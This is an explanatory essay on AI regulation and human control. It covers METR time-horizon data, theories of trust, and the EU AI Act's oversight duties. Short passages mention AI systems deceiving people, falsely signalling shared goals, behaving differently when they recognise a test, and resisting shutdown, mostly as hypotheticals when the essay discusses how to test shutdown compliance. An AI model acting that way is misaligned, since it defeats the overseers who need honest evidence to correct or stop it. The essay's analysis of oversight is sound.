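# Can regulation keep humans in control of increasingly capable AI, and what would justify trusting such systems?

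## What does it mean for humans to stay in control of an AI system?

Humans control an artificial intelligence (AI) system when they can decide what it does and can change or end it. Governments have made human control an aim of laws, bills and voluntary agreements, at first for programs that made decisions about individuals and more recently for systems that write software, do research and work through long tasks with little supervision. Human oversight is the narrower task of watching an AI system in use and correcting, overriding or stopping it. Oversight is one means to control, but it can exist without much control. An office with a reviewer at every desk may still have little control if the reviewers cannot tell when something has gone wrong or have no way to act.

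### Models, agents and the organisations behind them

An AI model is a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes how this learning works. Data passes through layers of connected units. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections, called weights, and the model gradually improves. Nobody writes down the rule behind a particular output, and researchers still understand the inner workings of these models poorly. An overseer who wants to know why a system refused someone's claim therefore can't find the reason by reading its code.

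A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Laws usually identify such models by how much computing power or money went into training them. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, a cost that keeps the number of companies at the frontier small.

A developer (a "provider" in EU law) is the company that builds a model or system and puts it on the market. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a bank, a hospital or a public agency. Some systems only answer questions, while others, called agents, use software tools such as a browser or a database to carry out many steps towards a goal, with little human input between steps.

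Developers, outside researchers and some governments run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Bengio and colleagues warn that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, a problem they call the "evaluation gap."

### Control over a decision, a system and its development

Suppose a public agency buys a system to screen claims for housing benefit. The system reads each claim and recommends payment or refusal. A caseworker then looks at the file and the recommendation, and approves or overrides it. This is control over a single decision. People who write about AI policy say the caseworker is "in the loop", because no claim is decided until she acts.

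After a year the agency lets the system settle simple claims without the caseworker. A supervisor now watches the refusal rate and the complaints. He can pull back a claim, limit the system to certain kinds of case, or switch it off. He is "on the loop" and has control over a system, meaning he can monitor, restrict or stop it. Decisions on simple claims now go ahead by default. Payments and refusals keep going out if the supervisor goes home early, whereas claims piled up on the caseworker's desk if she did.

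Later still, the agency replaces the screening system with an AI agent that writes to claimants for missing papers, checks their income against tax records, calculates the award and pays it. Nobody reads the individual steps. The agency's director can still be "in command", meaning she decides whether to use an agent, for which claims and on what conditions, and when to go back to caseworkers.

Being in command of a system's use is different from controlling its development, which means deciding what gets built and released. The director has no say in those decisions. The developer may replace the model her agent runs on with a more capable one, and she may learn of it from a release note. The developer's executives make these decisions, along with any government that has the legal power to intervene. Some of the decisions are irreversible. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers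 cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download. After release, each person with a copy decides how to use it and whether to remove its safeguards.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight that looks for patterns over many cases and may lead to retraining, and compliance oversight, in which officers enforce regulations and contracts. This scheme covers the use of an AI system for a specific task, not the decision whether to build a more powerful model. Its account of intervention is still useful at every level. A person can intervene only if she understands enough to recognise that something needs doing and has enough influence over the system to do it. Gaube and colleagues write that when an organisation gives her the responsibility without that power,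 it creates an illusion of human control.

Policy took up the three levels roughly in turn. Data protection law dealt with single decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The EU AI Act, proposed by the European Commission in 2021 and passed into law in 2024, regulates AI systems much as older laws regulate products. Its Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which are those used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring, credit or policing, or as safety components of products. Meanwhile, attention had moved to the frontier. In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for an AI Safety Summit and issued the Bletchley Declaration. As Bengio and colleagues recount, it identified particular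 safety risks at the "frontier" of AI, including misuse, cybersecurity and issues of control. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and India. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, and a few jurisdictions began to turn such practices into legal duties.

The later part of that history reflects a fear of loss of control, which means that an AI system acts outside what its developer or user authorised and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. Legal definitions vary. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for a more serious case, in which a system operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. They judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for that, based on evidence published before December 2025, and so before the hacking incidents of 2026.

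### Why more capable systems are harder to control

The caseworker in the benefits office had one recommendation to check, but the agent that replaced the screening system may take dozens of steps before anyone reviews its work. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, it will process a 20-step claim without error about 82% of the time, and a 100-step claim only about 37% of the time. In practice, mistakes affect later steps. If the agent misreads a payslip at the start, it will write the wrong letter and calculate the wrong award, and a reviewer who sees only the award has to work backwards to find out why.

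The faster a system acts, the less control its supervisor has over it. An agent that settles 500 claims an hour will have settled 4,000 by the end of an eight-hour day. If the supervisor notices a fault that evening, he can still switch the agent off, but too late to stop that day's payments and refusal letters.

Some outputs are also too complex for the checker to judge. A caseworker can redo a benefit calculation by hand, but not an analysis that links several thousand bank accounts to organised fraud. If the agent gives her such an analysis, she can only accept or reject its conclusion without checking it. She keeps her formal authority over the decision but lacks the understanding to use it well. The same thing can happen to the people who decide what to build next, once AI systems do a large share of the research they rely on.

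### How much work can an agent do between checks?

The time a deployer could leave between human checks depends partly on how long a task an AI agent can finish unaided. The best-known measurements come from METR, a research group that tests AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

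*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates with new results, describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it averages the times of those who succeed. An agent makes six attempts at each task. METR then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the task's length in human time, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

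The table gives results for models from two US developers, Anthropic (the Claude models) and OpenAI (GPT-5). The figures for the three oldest models are METR's January 2026 re-estimates, which used a larger set of tasks (METR, 2026). The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | METR first listed it | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
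|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | unreliable above 16 hours |

The last row is a result at the edge of what METR could measure. A newsletter commentary, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, put it at roughly 16 hours and repeated METR's warning about noise. When METR added the model to its page, it also added a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Lee explains that the problem began with Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of METR's hardest tasks and so left the group with little to set an upper limit. Lee quotes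 David Rein of METR insisting that the group was serious when it called the result "extremely noisy".

The exact numbers should be read with caution for other reasons too. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March, so the earlier and later rows are not strictly comparable. In a note that month on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

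The growth trend is more certain than any individual horizon. METR's January figures imply that the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst on the forum LessWrong, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's stronger professionals took on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

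A 16-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a skilled person, not how long an agent works alone. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This makes oversight harder, because an agent may finish work that would take a skilled person two days in a fraction of that time, with about an even chance of being wrong. An overseer also cannot use the length of a task to decide which results to distrust. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

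METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since they are self-contained and a computer can score the result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares METR's figures with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. He finds that models complete tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward. METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview four hours at the same success rate. Some of the gap arises because METR uses the time a task would take a skilled person who is new to it. Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times faster, but even a tenfold correction would not close the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI, and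 none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

METR has since tried to measure some of this messier work. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised coverage in *MIT Technology Review*. Models kept improving on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but did worse on work that called for judgment. When asked to design new evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

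These weaknesses should not reassure us. A deployer that timed its checks by the headline time horizon would be relying on an agent that fails far more often on the deployer's own messy cases than on METR's tasks. Human checkers also have no answer key for the tasks on which models lag.

### Who decides what gets built

Control over development is the hardest of the three levels to observe from outside. METR spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who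 find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

METR found that human researchers remained in control of the process and used the models largely as research assistants. It also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. If that trend went far enough, it would become recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human input. Anthropic's executives could still hold every formal power to approve or halt a new model at that point, but they would be basing their decisions on experiments that AI systems had designed, run and written up.

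Anthropic had not released the models behind the speed-up, so no deployer had used them, and METR's study was one of the few outside assessments of their effects. The study was heavily redacted, and Naam blames Anthropic for removing the most compelling evidence.

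## What is trust in an AI system, and when is it justified?

Most people who depend on AI systems know even less about them than the readers of METR's redacted study. A claimant cannot inspect the AI agent that decides his housing benefit, and the caseworker who explains the decision to him probably can't either. They have to trust the system or the people who chose it, and a regulator needs to know whether that trust is justified.

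Philosophers disagree about what trust is and how it relates to reliance and monitoring, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains. A few of their distinctions still help in deciding whether a system is fit for use.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting other people differs from merely relying on them because it means relying on their good will. She imagined shoppers who have no choice but to keep buying food from a local shop after someone has poisoned some of it. They may count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, but they no longer trust their fellow customers. In another example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, since they were relying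 on his habits and not on his concern for them.

People who trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that many later philosophers ignored the second half of that phrase and treated every breach of trust as a betrayal. The difference matters when the trusted party is a company. For example, a developer lets the public down if it carelessly skips a safety test, but betrays the public if it hides a failed test.

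Baier also analysed trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with C, something A cares about. B usually has some discretion in looking after C and can overstep it without malice. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant well. An AI agent with permission to check a claimant's income would overstep in the same way if it also amended her tax record.

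An AI system is trustworthy if it behaves as claimed, whether or not anyone trusts it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that policy should aim for trustworthiness more than for trust. *What we don't understand about trust* (O'Neill, 2013) calls the goal of more trust in society "a stupid aim", because sensible people want to place their trust where it is deserved. Her BBC Reith Lectures, excerpted in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), describe how people do this by tracing a specific claim to its source and running some checks on that source. O'Neill did not think that checking could replace trust, because trust is needed only where proof is missing, and every system of checks ends with a checker whom somebody has to trust.

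Trust in an AI system is justified when people rely on a claim about the system because there is good evidence for it, not because of reputation or familiarity. Such trust falls short of certainty and does not require the system to have good will.

### Trust in a contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) turned similar ideas into definitions for AI. On their account, a person trusts an AI model to keep a "contract" when she believes the model can keep it and accepts that she will be vulnerable if it does not. If she sees no risk, she is not trusting the model. The contract can be any explicitly stated behaviour that she expects from the model, and need not be a legal document.

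To show why trust needs an explicit contract, they describe a model that answers yes-or-no questions and is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation of the model's behaviour shows that it is usually right about one group of people and usually wrong about another, a user can trust it for the first group, even though its overall accuracy has not changed. Trusting the model to be correct therefore means being able to tell when it will be correct.

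Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if it results from the system's ability to keep the contract. Suppose caseworkers trust a screening system because its interface looks polished. Good interfaces and good models often go together, since both cost money, but the interface does not make the predictions accurate. The caseworkers' trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent. Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment to distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust. Researchers measure how much people trust a system, make the system better or worse, and measure again. If the agency ran a trial of a deliberately weakened version and the caseworkers trusted it just as much, their trust would be coming from something other than the system's performance.

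Warranted trust can come from a system's reasoning or from its behaviour. A patient may trust a doctor because she cites respectable studies, or because she has a long record of correct diagnoses. Because frontier models are so opaque, most trust in them has to come from behaviour. Jacovi and colleagues describe this as trust in the evaluation scheme. The scheme deserves trust if the tested cases resemble those the system will meet, and if a system can pass only when it is able to do what it is trusted to do. Records from real use are the most realistic evidence, but nobody controls which cases they include. Test sets allow that control but are artificial.

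Stating the contract is often the hard part. For example, no one can test the claim that "the system treats claimants fairly" until the agency chooses a formal measure of fairness. There are several such measures, each captures a different aspect of fairness, and no system can satisfy them all.

The account is of limited use for public policy because it concerns an individual user who accepts a risk. In the benefits office, the director decides to trust the agent, but the claimants bear most of the risk and cannot take their claims elsewhere. A regulator who checks the agent does so on behalf of people who never agreed to depend on it.

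### Europe's idea of trustworthy AI

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements.

| Requirement | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, users' ability to make their own choices, human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability |
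| Privacy and data governance | Data protection, data quality, rules on who may see the data |
| Transparency | Documentation, explanations, telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, feedback from those affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, effects on individuals, society and democracy |
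| Accountability | Audits, reporting of harm, open treatment of trade-offs, redress |

Jacovi and colleagues suggest that each requirement can serve as the basis for a contract. Most of the requirements need much more work first. An engineer can test accuracy against a number but has nothing to measure for a duty to consider effects on democracy. Researchers also don't agree on what makes an AI system trustworthy, as *Keep Trusting* notes in discussing the guidelines.

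The European Commission wanted trust mainly because it wanted people to use AI. In its 2020 white paper, it blamed a lack of trust for slow uptake and called for an "ecosystem of trust". Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act aimed to promote the technology and address its risks. Article 1 of the final Act kept the aim of promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, but according to *Beyond trustworthy AI*, the Act contains no explicit policy goal for human trust.

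*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) argues that the European Commission's proposed AI Act treated acceptable risk as if it were trustworthiness. The proposal banned practices whose risks the Commission considered unacceptable. A high-risk system could be sold, and counted as trustworthy, if it passed a conformity assessment and its remaining risks were acceptable. In many cases the developer could carry out that assessment itself.

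Whether an AI system is trustworthy is a separate question from whether its risks are acceptable. A spam filter that catches 70% of junk mail when its maker claims 99% is not trustworthy, but the risk is easy to accept. A system that identifies faces in a crowd may work exactly as its maker claims and still threaten people's rights so seriously that no government should accept it. Deciding whether a risk is acceptable means judging how much harm to tolerate, and Laux and colleagues object that the proposal left much of that judgment to companies that wanted to sell the product. They also object to relying on a label that a product receives before it reaches the market, because trust in a system and the institution using it has to be earned through continuing checks.

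Outside assessors might not solve the problem. Under the proposal, developers could choose the "notified body" (an approved outside assessor) that examined their system, and would pay its fee. Laux and colleagues warn that assessors might be lenient with clients in the hope of repeat business, and that very large developers would make this worse.

Their article concerns the 2021 proposal, but the final Act still requires that someone judge a high-risk system's remaining risks acceptable. The Commission's approach has some merit, because an authority has to decide at some point whether a product may go on sale, and "acceptable risk" at least gives it a threshold to argue about. The criticism applies more strongly to the CE marking, the sign of conformity that high-risk systems carry, as do toys and machinery. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the mark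 as a kind of heuristic that lets a buyer rely on a system without examining it. The buyer learns only that somebody judged the risks tolerable, but may conclude that the system will work as advertised.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers reject the idea of trusting an AI system. If trust is reliance on another's good will, as Baier thought, we cannot trust a benefits agent, because it has none. Laux and colleagues report the view that AI may be reliable but cannot be a genuine object of trust, because it lacks human qualities such as intentions. Jacovi and colleagues partly avoid the objection by limiting their account of trust to automation that users credit with human-like intelligence, and they speak of reliance for other automation. Oddly, this means users could trust a chatty assistant but only rely on a better-tested program that prints a number.

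Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, takes the other side. He argues that, for regulatory purposes, AI systems exercise a form of agency because they adapt to the signals they get from people and give more weight to some human inputs than to others. He points to research in which models behaved deceptively or falsely signalled that they shared human objectives. He does not claim that AI systems are conscious or have feelings.

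If the sceptics are right, regulators should ask which people and institutions deserve trust, rather than ask the public to trust AI. The developer, the agency and the auditor can all make promises that a court can enforce. The public would trust the agency with their benefits, and the agency would merely rely on the AI agent. Several of the EU's seven requirements already fit this division. Accuracy concerns the machine's reliability, while only an organisation can provide redress.

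The objection does not lower the standard of evidence, however. An engineer needs good evidence before she relies on a bridge, although nobody thinks that bridges have good will. Maggetti's examples show why such evidence is harder to get for AI. Kant's neighbours could rely on his habits because he kept them whether or not anyone was watching. If a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested, a clean test record gives a regulator little evidence of how it will behave outside tests.

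### Rules that assume failure

Nobody can guarantee that an overseer or auditor will do the job well, but the rules can allow for failure. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, borrows this approach from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who described a "paradox of democracy". Citizens can trust a democratic government partly because its institutions are built on distrust of the people who run them. Voters can remove bad officials, and courts can overrule them. Juries work similarly, since twelve people are harder to corrupt than one.

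Laux applies the idea to the people who oversee AI systems. They may lack the competence to spot errors, or may have incentives to look away, and they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. He derives six principles from Sztompka's work. In the benefits office they might work as follows:

- **Justification.** The agency explains why it uses the agent and produces evidence that its overseers can do their job.
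- **Periodical mandates.** Outside auditors rotate, so that none comes to depend on one developer's fees.
- **Collective decisions.** Several people decide the most serious cases together.
- **Limited competence of institutions.** No single body both runs the checks and rules on whether they were good enough.
- **Justiciability and accountability.** Claimants can appeal and go to court.
- **Transparency.** The agency publishes how well its overseers perform, in terms that a claimant can follow.

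These principles can conflict. Rotation protects auditors from capture but replaces experienced people with newcomers. Group decisions help only under the right conditions, because members may amplify each other's mistakes. The draft AI Act required two people to confirm an identification by certain biometric systems. Laux remarks that if the purpose was better judgment, the draft should have required a third person, since two are too few for their errors to cancel out. He expects his principles to improve overseers' incentives but is less sure they will improve competence. He bases these expectations on democratic theory and calls for experiments to test how overseers behave.

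O'Neill's lectures on audits and targets in British public services give a reason not to simply add more checks. She argued that managers chose performance indicators because they were easy to measure, which gave schools a reason to pick easier exams and hospitals a reason to favour the procedures that shortened waiting lists fastest. Requiring an agency to publish how often its caseworkers overrule the AI agent may similarly encourage them to aim for whichever rate looks good. O'Neill preferred what she called intelligent accountability, in which professionals explain their work to independent people with the time and experience to understand and judge it.

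### A test for justified trust

None of these writers offers a short test that a regulator could apply to a particular claim about a particular system. The four conditions below are a synthesis of their arguments, and none of them proposes the test in this form. Trust in a claim is justified when:

1. the claim is specific about what the system will do and in what conditions;
2. the evidence would look different if the claim were false;
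3. the evidence comes through a channel that the developer does not control;
4. someone is able to act when the claim fails.

The demand for a specific claim comes from Baier's question of what A is trusting B with, and from the explicit contract in Jacovi and colleagues. The condition on evidence comes from their rule that a system should be able to pass an evaluation only if it can keep the contract. The need for an independent channel follows from O'Neill's emphasis on checking sources and from the problem of assessors paid by the developer. The last condition, that somebody must actually hold developers to account, rests on Laux and colleagues' argument that the mere possibility of doing so does not justify trust.

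Much of the evidence that regulators receive fails the second condition. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) argues that an inspector can see that an agency assigned and trained a human overseer, but not whether she could overturn a wrong decision, because the paperwork looks the same either way. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the argument does not depend on it.

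Airliner certification shows how a claim can meet all four conditions. Safety rules require that everyone on board a large airliner be able to get out within 90 seconds with half the exits out of use. A manufacturer can show this by filling a darkened cabin with volunteers, blocking half the exits and timing the evacuation. If the claim were false, people would still be inside when the time ran out. The aviation authority can have its own staff watch the test, and it can refuse the certificate or later ground the aircraft.

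Aviation also shows what happens when one condition is weak. The US regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking of the 737 MAX. Regulators around the world had the power to ground the aircraft, but they used it only in 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people.

The claim "this model will accept being shut down" leaves open who gives the order, how long the model may take to stop, and whether the order covers copies running on other machines. A more specific claim is that when an authorised operator sends the stop command, this version of the agent, using these tools, ends all its processes within 60 seconds and does nothing to delay or avoid the stop.

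The easiest evidence to get is the model's own answer when asked whether it would comply with an order to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that models that would comply answer yes 99% of the time and models that would resist answer yes 95% of the time. A regulator who initially put the chance of compliance at 50% should raise it to only about 51% after hearing a yes. Watching the agent stop in the middle of real work would be better evidence. If compliant models stopped in 99% of such trials and resistant ones in only 10%, a single successful trial would raise the probability from 50% to about 91%. But resistant models that could recognise a trial might stop in nearly all of them, and the result would then be worth little more than the model's answer. How far testing can get around this problem is a hard question.

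The bare claim also falls short on the other conditions. If the developer runs the trials and publishes a summary, it controls the channel through which others get the evidence. Someone must also be able to act, and a deployer can disconnect its own agent but cannot stop copies that other people have downloaded.

A regulator may do better to ask for a claim about the operator rather than the model, namely that the operator can cut off the agent's computing power and its access to other systems within 60 seconds, whatever the agent does. An inspector can check this by cutting off both. In Baier's terms, the regulator would then no longer need anything like good will from the model. The claim holds only while the agent cannot find a way around the cutoff, so a more capable system would need a new inspection.

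### Why public trust is a poor guide

Surveys measure whether people say they trust AI, but O'Neill gives reasons to doubt that their answers reveal much. Someone may trust her doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack, and to answer a pollster she has to average the two. People also say they mistrust institutions whose services they keep using. Their behaviour is better evidence of trust when they have alternatives, but people who need housing benefit have to deal with the agency whether or not they trust it. Laux and colleagues add that survey questions are often too general to apply to any particular system. One survey question was whether people trusted "the AI science community to do what is right".

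Laux and colleagues reviewed several experiments on what affects people's trust in AI in public services, and the results were mixed. In one, participants gave more weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from human experts, and the algorithm's transparency made little difference. In another, US residents trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones. None of the studies in the review used participants from the EU, whose trust the AI Act was meant to win.

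The public can trust an AI system too little or too much. Maggetti points out that people who distrust a reliable system lose its benefits, while people who trust an unreliable one let its errors through. He recommends "watchful trust", which allows people to rely on a system while someone keeps monitoring it.

A government might get better survey results on trust in AI without improving any system. In a Japanese experiment, more people trusted an AI-assisted plan for nursing care when the researcher told them that a human was involved in the decision. Laux and colleagues warn that such an assurance may raise trust even if the human has little or no effect on the outcome.

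## What do laws that require human oversight oblige anyone to do?

Participants in the Japanese nursing-care experiment were told that a human was involved in the decision, but not how well that human did the job. A law can likewise require that someone be able to intervene without setting a standard for how well they do it.

The European Union has written the most detailed rules on human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act imposes duties on the developer of a high-risk system, and Article 26 imposes duties on the deployer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a right to the person affected by an automated decision. That right already applies, but the AI Act duties will not bind anyone until December 2027 at the earliest.

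### What the developer must build

Article 14 of the EU AI Act first requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, online text as amended in July 2026). The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) note in *Better together* that the Act does not state human autonomy as a purpose of oversight, although much of the legal literature does.

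Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The developer can build them into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the developer of a benefits system might add a stop button and write in the manual that a second caseworker should look at every refusal.

Article 14(4) then lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

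1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

A safe stop is harder to provide for an AI agent than for a program that only gives recommendations. If a supervisor stops a benefits agent after it has cancelled an old award but before it has set up the new one, the claimant gets nothing. A safe stop would have to finish or undo the change.

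All five items describe abilities, so the developer may have complied with every one of them even if a caseworker with an override button never presses it.

Article 14(5) comes closest to requiring that a human check something. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police and border authorities are obvious customers for these systems, so the exception could cover much of how these systems are used.

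### What the deployer must organise

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. When a system makes or assists decisions about people in one of the Act's listed areas, the deployer must tell them. The deployer must also suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities, but only after it has found reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

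The Act does not define "necessary support". Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources when carrying out the developer's oversight measures. The deployer therefore decides how many reviewers to employ, how many cases each one handles and whether to test their work. Corrêa and colleagues argue that this freedom implies a duty to work out the overseer's tasks and test them first, but the Act does not state this duty. They worry that without it too much of the burden will fall on the individual overseer, whom they call the weakest link.

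They also see a mismatch, because the developer chooses the oversight measures but the deployer knows the office, the staff and the people affected. The Act does not require the two to design the measures together before first use, although developers must monitor their products after sale and can learn from deployers then.

In practice, complying may require very little. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, firms tend to offer an organisational chart as proof that they have met Article 26(2). Like the paperwork that Bauer criticises, a chart gives a regulator no reason to trust the oversight.

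The EU has also weakened a related duty. Article 4 used to oblige developers and deployers to take measures to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July 2026, they have only had to support the development of that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. The overseers of high-risk systems will still need the "necessary" training under Article 26.

### When does a human reviewer make a decision human?

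In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that companies unsure what oversight should involve can look to the GDPR for guidance. Article 22 restricts only decisions based solely on automated processing. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result.

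Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a bank can have an employee sign off on each credit refusal and claim that a human made the decision. The applicant then loses the article's rights, even if the employee approves whatever the system recommends.

European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole early on. Their joint working party advised that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and called anything less a "token gesture". Corrêa and colleagues add that a reviewer may also make no difference to the outcome for lack of time or training.

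The EU Court of Justice narrowed the opening further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving such a score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the agency would not have made a decision and the bank could not have explained the score.

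In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue from the ruling that a decision can count as automated even when the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise, if the machine's result was decisive. On this reading, a bank could train its reviewer, give her full authority and warn her about automation bias, as the AI Act requires, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

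This goes somewhat beyond the facts of the case, which involved two companies rather than a reviewer checking her own bank's system. The reasoning carries over fairly well, since an applicant is no better off if the score that determines her outcome comes from inside the bank. But someone would have to prove that the score determined the outcome, which Laux and Ruschemeier consider almost impossible for an outsider. If reviewers uphold 99% of a system's recommendations, they may be approving everything without looking, or the system may be right 99% of the time.

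### Can a court test whether an overseer was aware of her bias?

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. It does not name algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are, and the Act's drafting history barely explains why only automation bias was included.

The developer must enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias. Research links the bias to the design of the screen, but also to tiredness, workload, training and whether reviewers have to answer for their decisions. The developer controls the screen and the manual, while the deployer controls most of the other factors. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that Article 26 obliges deployers to act on the causes they control, but the article does not mention automation bias.

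Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning in the manual is not enough, because the Act requires oversight to be effective, and nobody can know whether it is without checking that the warning works. This is a good argument from the wording, but a developer could reply that Parliament and the Council chose the words "remain aware" when they could have required fewer errors. A developer might also protect itself by displaying doubts about every output, which would push reviewers to overrule correct recommendations. This would harm the deployer and the people whose decisions were wrongly overturned.

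A breach would be hard to prove under either reading. Awareness is a state of mind, and psychologists need many decisions to establish a bias, while a court usually has only one disputed decision before it. Rerunning the office's work as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the reviewers had been told and check time stamps for signs of inattention.

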